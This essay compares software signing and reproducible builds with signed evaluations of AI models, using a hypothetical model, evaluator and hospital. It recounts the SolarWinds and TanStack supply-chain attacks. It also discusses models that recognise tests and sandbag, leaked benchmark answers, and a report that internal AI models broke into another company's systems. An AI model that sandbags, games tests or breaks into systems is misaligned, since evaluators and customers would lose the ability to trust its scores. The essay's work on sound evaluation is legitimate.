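Someone who rebuilds a binary gets either the same hash or a different one. If Alder reran all 100 hacking tasks, the transcripts would differ from the developer's even if both parties were honest, so their hashes would never match. The parties would have to compare scores and agree on how large a difference is normal. Matching scores are much weaker evidence than matching hashes, because two runs could each solve 12 tasks but not the same 12, whereas two different binaries practically never have the same hash.

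Limited access is at least as big an obstacle. Anyone can download Bitcoin's source code, so a user can ask for ten signatures and expect to get them, but only people the developer has invited can fully rerun a test on a closed model. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection, so at present the hospital would probably not find two signers.

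An evaluation also requires someone to judge what the outputs mean. Two builders who compile Bitcoin's software will get the same file whatever their opinions of Bitcoin. Alder and the developer read the same transcript of task 58 and disagreed about whether the model had solved it. They disagreed even more about whether the whole test supported the developer's conclusion, and rerunning the test would not settle either question.

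Finally, a language model receives the test as text and may behave differently if that text shows signs of being a test, whereas ordinary source code doesn't change when an outside party compiles it. Ten evaluators could therefore get nearly the same score and all be wrong about how the model behaves with customers.

Software has a version of this last problem too. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts malicious code into the programs it compiles. Reproducible builds, which Bitcoin Magazine calls the antidote, don't seem to fully solve this. Bitcoin's builders deliberately use identical tools, so if those tools were compromised, all the builders could produce the same bad file and sign the same hash. Someone has to check the tools too, just as someone has to check a test harness that evaluators share.

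Part of an evaluation can still work like a reproducible build, because calculating the score from fixed transcripts is ordinary computing. Heron 2's scoring program compares answers with known solutions, so anyone with the transcripts, the solutions and the program should get an identical results file. Several evaluators could sign the hash of that file, and a customer could require a minimum number of signatures, as Bitcoin users do. The evaluators' statements about the model's behaviour and the test's quality would stay separate from these signatures. Signing a shared hash wouldn't work if another AI model graded the answers, unless the parties could repeat the grader's calculations exactly.

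### Malicious code with valid signatures

Software provenance doesn't show that a program is free of flaws either, and attackers have taken advantage of this several times.

The best-known case involved SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that several updates signed with SolarWinds' digital signature between March and May 2020 contained a backdoor. Governments and companies around the world installed them from SolarWinds' website.

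Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* concludes that the attackers probably inserted their code before the final stages of the build, a method they seem to have tested as early as October 2019 by adding empty pieces of code. SolarWinds then signed the malicious code with the rest of the file, so the attackers didn't need to forge the signature. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since it was signed.

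More detailed attestations don't remove the problem. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of programming libraries on the JavaScript registry npm. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI. SLSA (2026) explains how these packages came to have valid attestations:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
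2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that TanStack's release process also used.
3. When the release process next ran, the planted code found the token that proved the process's identity. The attacker used it to sign and publish the malicious packages.

The attestations named the correct source repository, build service and release process. A customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. Both of the runs that published malware had ended in failure, a clue that the attestations did not include. SLSA notes that standard checking tools don't check for failed runs, although an alert could have shortened the attack by hours.

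In a similar attack three weeks later, attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several of Red Hat's repositories, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Malicious versions of at least 32 packages were then published, all with valid provenance. Together, they averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

Independent rebuilders would have helped in only one of these two later cases. A rebuilder using TanStack's genuine source code and a clean cache would have got a different file, which would have exposed the attack. But Red Hat's malicious code was in the source repositories, so rebuilding the packages would have reproduced the malware. Repeating an evaluation has the same weakness, because if Alder repeats a flawed test perfectly, it will confirm a flawed result.

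### Failures that pass every signature check

Even a bound claim can be wrong. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stable reference as necessary but not sufficient for a useful security claim. The hospital could have the right files, two honest signers and a perfect record of the run, and still draw the wrong conclusion for one of the following reasons.

#### Tests that don't measure what they claim

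A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

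A good exam for people can be a poor test of a model. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers, which language models find hard. Someone could correctly sign the statement "the model scored 90% on AIME", but a customer who bought the model for engineering calculations might still find that it handles large numbers poorly.

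Faulty scoring can do similar damage. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the tasks in this popular programming test, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the entire test, had flawed checks that rejected working solutions. The best models were failing only about 19% of the test, so many of those failures may have been correct answers.

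On a hacking test, such faults would make the model look safer, so Heron 2's developer would have little incentive to look for them.

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for test designers, who should define the ability they want to measure precisely, choose tasks that represent it, and keep other skills from affecting the score. For instance, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model. If the hacking test rejected an answer because of a missing bracket, it would be measuring formatting skill. An evaluator could answer each question on the checklist and sign the answers.

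A further check is to compare tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two tests of the same skill should agree to some extent, which researchers call convergent validity. A test should also be distinguishable from tests of other skills, which is discriminant validity. The usual mathematical approach treats each score as a combination of a few hidden abilities and an error specific to that test:

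```
score on a test = (weight × hacking ability) + (weight × other abilities) + error
```

Researchers estimate the weights from many models' scores on many tests. If the hacking test depended mostly on the ability to follow long instructions, a low score would be weak evidence about a model's hacking ability. This method needs a lot of data, and it can't help if all the available tests share a fault, such as a tight time limit.

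#### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, looked for this in four base models, which have been through the first and largest stage of training but haven't yet learned to behave as assistants.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to produce other questions from the same test, with the answers. The paper counts a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, along with the reference answer, and none of it was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the original typo "examble". It also reproduced 80% of a school mathematics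 test and 35% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjusted score shouldn't be read as an estimate of the model's true ability. It may be too low, since ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without relying on the leak. The method also wouldn't detect cases where a model learned from a leaked question but can't recite it.

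Later training also shows signs of leaks. Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can complete tasks on a computer, with the grading rules hidden from the agent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules while working on nine of 63 tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the figures were 34 and six out of 66.

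In one task asking for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden grader used. Those ranges might partly be common knowledge among musicians, and an automatic judge made the counts. But the earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the researchers were repeating, had found stronger evidence, because the model kept following a hidden rule even after someone edited the task to contradict it.

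The best remedy is to use questions the model can't have seen. One way is to alter existing tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, though some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder. Another way is to generate new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) presents a system for this called FLAME. To check for memorisation, the researchers tested whether models could reconstruct the exact wording of a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, which is hard without having seen it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did this much less often for FLAME's questions than for existing benchmarks.

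An evaluator's statement should include when the questions were written, who has seen them, and how the model scored on any new ones. On a hacking test, leaked solutions would normally raise Heron 2's score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. That mistake is safer than understating the danger, unless the model also uses what it remembers to recognise the test.

#### Runs that nobody reports

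Suppose Heron 2 has a 20% chance of solving each of the 100 hacking tasks, so that its average score is 20, exactly the level that triggers stricter safeguards. In a single run, it has about a 46% chance of scoring below 20. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one score is below 20 rises to about 95%. The developer can then put that run in the bundle and leave out the other four. (The scores would vary less if the model always solved the same tasks.)

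A developer can also choose which version of a model to evaluate, as Meta did when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. Outsiders noticed because they could download the released model. They usually can't download a closed model, and they rarely have another party's result to compare with the developer's.

Registering tests beforehand makes omissions easier to see. Before the run, the developer would sign a plan and enter it in a transparency log:

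> We will run version 1.3 of the hacking test once, between 1 and 5 June, on the files with root hash 5be0… We will report all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each.

The later results would refer to this plan by its hash. If the log contained five plans for Heron 2 and only one result, the hospital could ask about the other four.

Today's reporting formats have no established place for such commitments. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave them out of Evaluation Cards, which draw on what people publish after a test, and expect separate registration systems to record them.

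A developer can get around registration by running the test privately until it gets a low score, and only then registering a plan. It might have to repeat the low score in the official run, but it could choose settings it knows will help. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping some tasks secret until the plan is in the log. For example, Alder could commit to 40 new tasks by hash in May, receive the developer's plan, and reveal the tasks only when the official run begins. An enclave that logs every start would also reveal abandoned runs, unless the developer ran them somewhere else.

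#### Models that behave differently during a test

The SolarWinds backdoor was designed to recognise when someone might be testing it. It waited up to two weeks before doing anything. According to Microsoft, it then looked for security software and checked whether the name of the network contained the word "test". If anything looked suspicious, it shut down. A careful customer who tried the update in a laboratory for a week would have seen nothing wrong and could honestly have signed a statement saying so.

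Language models may do something similar without anyone having programmed them to. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 were partly about this. The Kimi findings suggest that a model could recognise a test by remembering its hidden rules, although reciting the rules doesn't show that the model has recognised the test or changed its behaviour as a result.

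This is harder to investigate than a backdoor. Microsoft's analysts could read the backdoor's code and list the conditions it checked, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model would probably recognise it again.

Evaluators can hide the obvious signs of a test, for example by using code from a real company instead of an invented one. If they have access to records of ordinary use, they can compare the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in the test. If they suspect sandbagging, they can briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks and check whether its score rises by more than so little training could explain. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it treats tests differently.

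Most of these methods need far more access than Alder had. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels and first list sandbagging investigations at the second. A short outside review should therefore include a sentence such as "We did not check whether the model recognised the test." An evaluator that did check should name its methods, because "we found no sandbagging" could mean either a month of experiments or a quick look at the transcripts.

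#### One system and the whole company

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues used the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part of an AI company and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They describe four forms. One is configuration drift, and the others would look like this for Heron 2:

- **Portfolio blindness:** Alder tests Heron 2, but the developer also has a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions and access to more tools.
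- **Unsafe combinations:** Heron 2 refuses a harmful request in an ordinary conversation. Someone then builds it into an agent that splits the same request into twenty harmless-looking steps.
- **Mismatched security:** The public website has excellent protection, but the model's files sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the safeguards.

In each case, Alder's finding would be correct, but a reader could still get the wrong idea about the company. The first form had already caused harm by the summer of 2026, when internal models at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face would not have learned of that risk from a favourable evaluation of a public OpenAI model, however well signed.

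The monitoring gap that METR found at Anthropic in March was an example of an unsafe combination of agents and monitoring. Someone who tested each separately might have approved both.

The obvious remedy is to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, and METR's joint report on four companies took a step in that direction. But it is far more expensive than reviewing one test. For smaller reviews, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions under which a finding about one part would hold for the whole company. Alder's list might be short: "This finding concerns Heron 2 only. We know of at least two other models at the company and have not tested them."

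The hospital can also make an abstraction error, by assuming that Alder's results apply to its own use of Heron 2. Alder tested the model without tools, but the hospital wants to connect it to patient records. A model that is harmless when it can only write text could delete a file or send it to the wrong person once it has that access, so the hospital needs to test the model with the records connected.

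### Whether a signature invites too much trust

One objection is that people will see the word "signed", overlook these qualifications and stop asking questions. The software cases partly support this. The security company HiddenLayer writes that the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid digital certificate. HiddenLayer is clearly right on this point, although it benefits from the view that signatures aren't enough because it sells a product that scans models for malicious content.

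The TanStack attack is a more worrying example because the people who misunderstood the attestations follow software security. Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. SLSA had to explain that npm's attestations reach only Level 2, which doesn't require the isolation that would have blocked the attack. If technical writers can overstate an attestation by a whole level, a hospital's purchasing department could easily take "co-signed by Alder" to mean "Alder says it is safe".

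However, without a signed statement, customers usually get a vaguer document. A letter that reads "we reviewed the developer's evaluation and found it satisfactory" doesn't explain what the review involved, and many customers will assume it covered more than it did. In its statement, Alder specifies what it did and what it left unchecked. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for explicit assurance levels, which help readers see which assumptions are untested.

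Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different readers. The narrow wording helps people who read the statement, but not those who see only a green tick, which may well make them more confident than an unsigned letter would. SLSA's verification summaries exist so that customers don't have to examine the underlying evidence, and busy organisations will want the same for AI evaluations. How often people would misread a co-signed evaluation is unknown and can't be inferred from the software cases. Researchers could study this fairly easily by giving one group of buyers a letter, another a badge and a third Alder's full statement, then asking each group what Alder had checked.

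The format can reduce the risk in the meantime. It could leave out any overall verdict and make a statement invalid unless it lists what the evaluator didn't check. Customers' software could then look for particular claims instead of a particular signature. The hospital might require evidence from someone other than the developer that the scoring was correct, that the test used adequate output limits, and that the model on sale is the model tested. Alder's July statement would satisfy only the first requirement, with one disputed task. The software would reject Heron 2 and list evidence for the other two points as missing, even though both signatures were valid.
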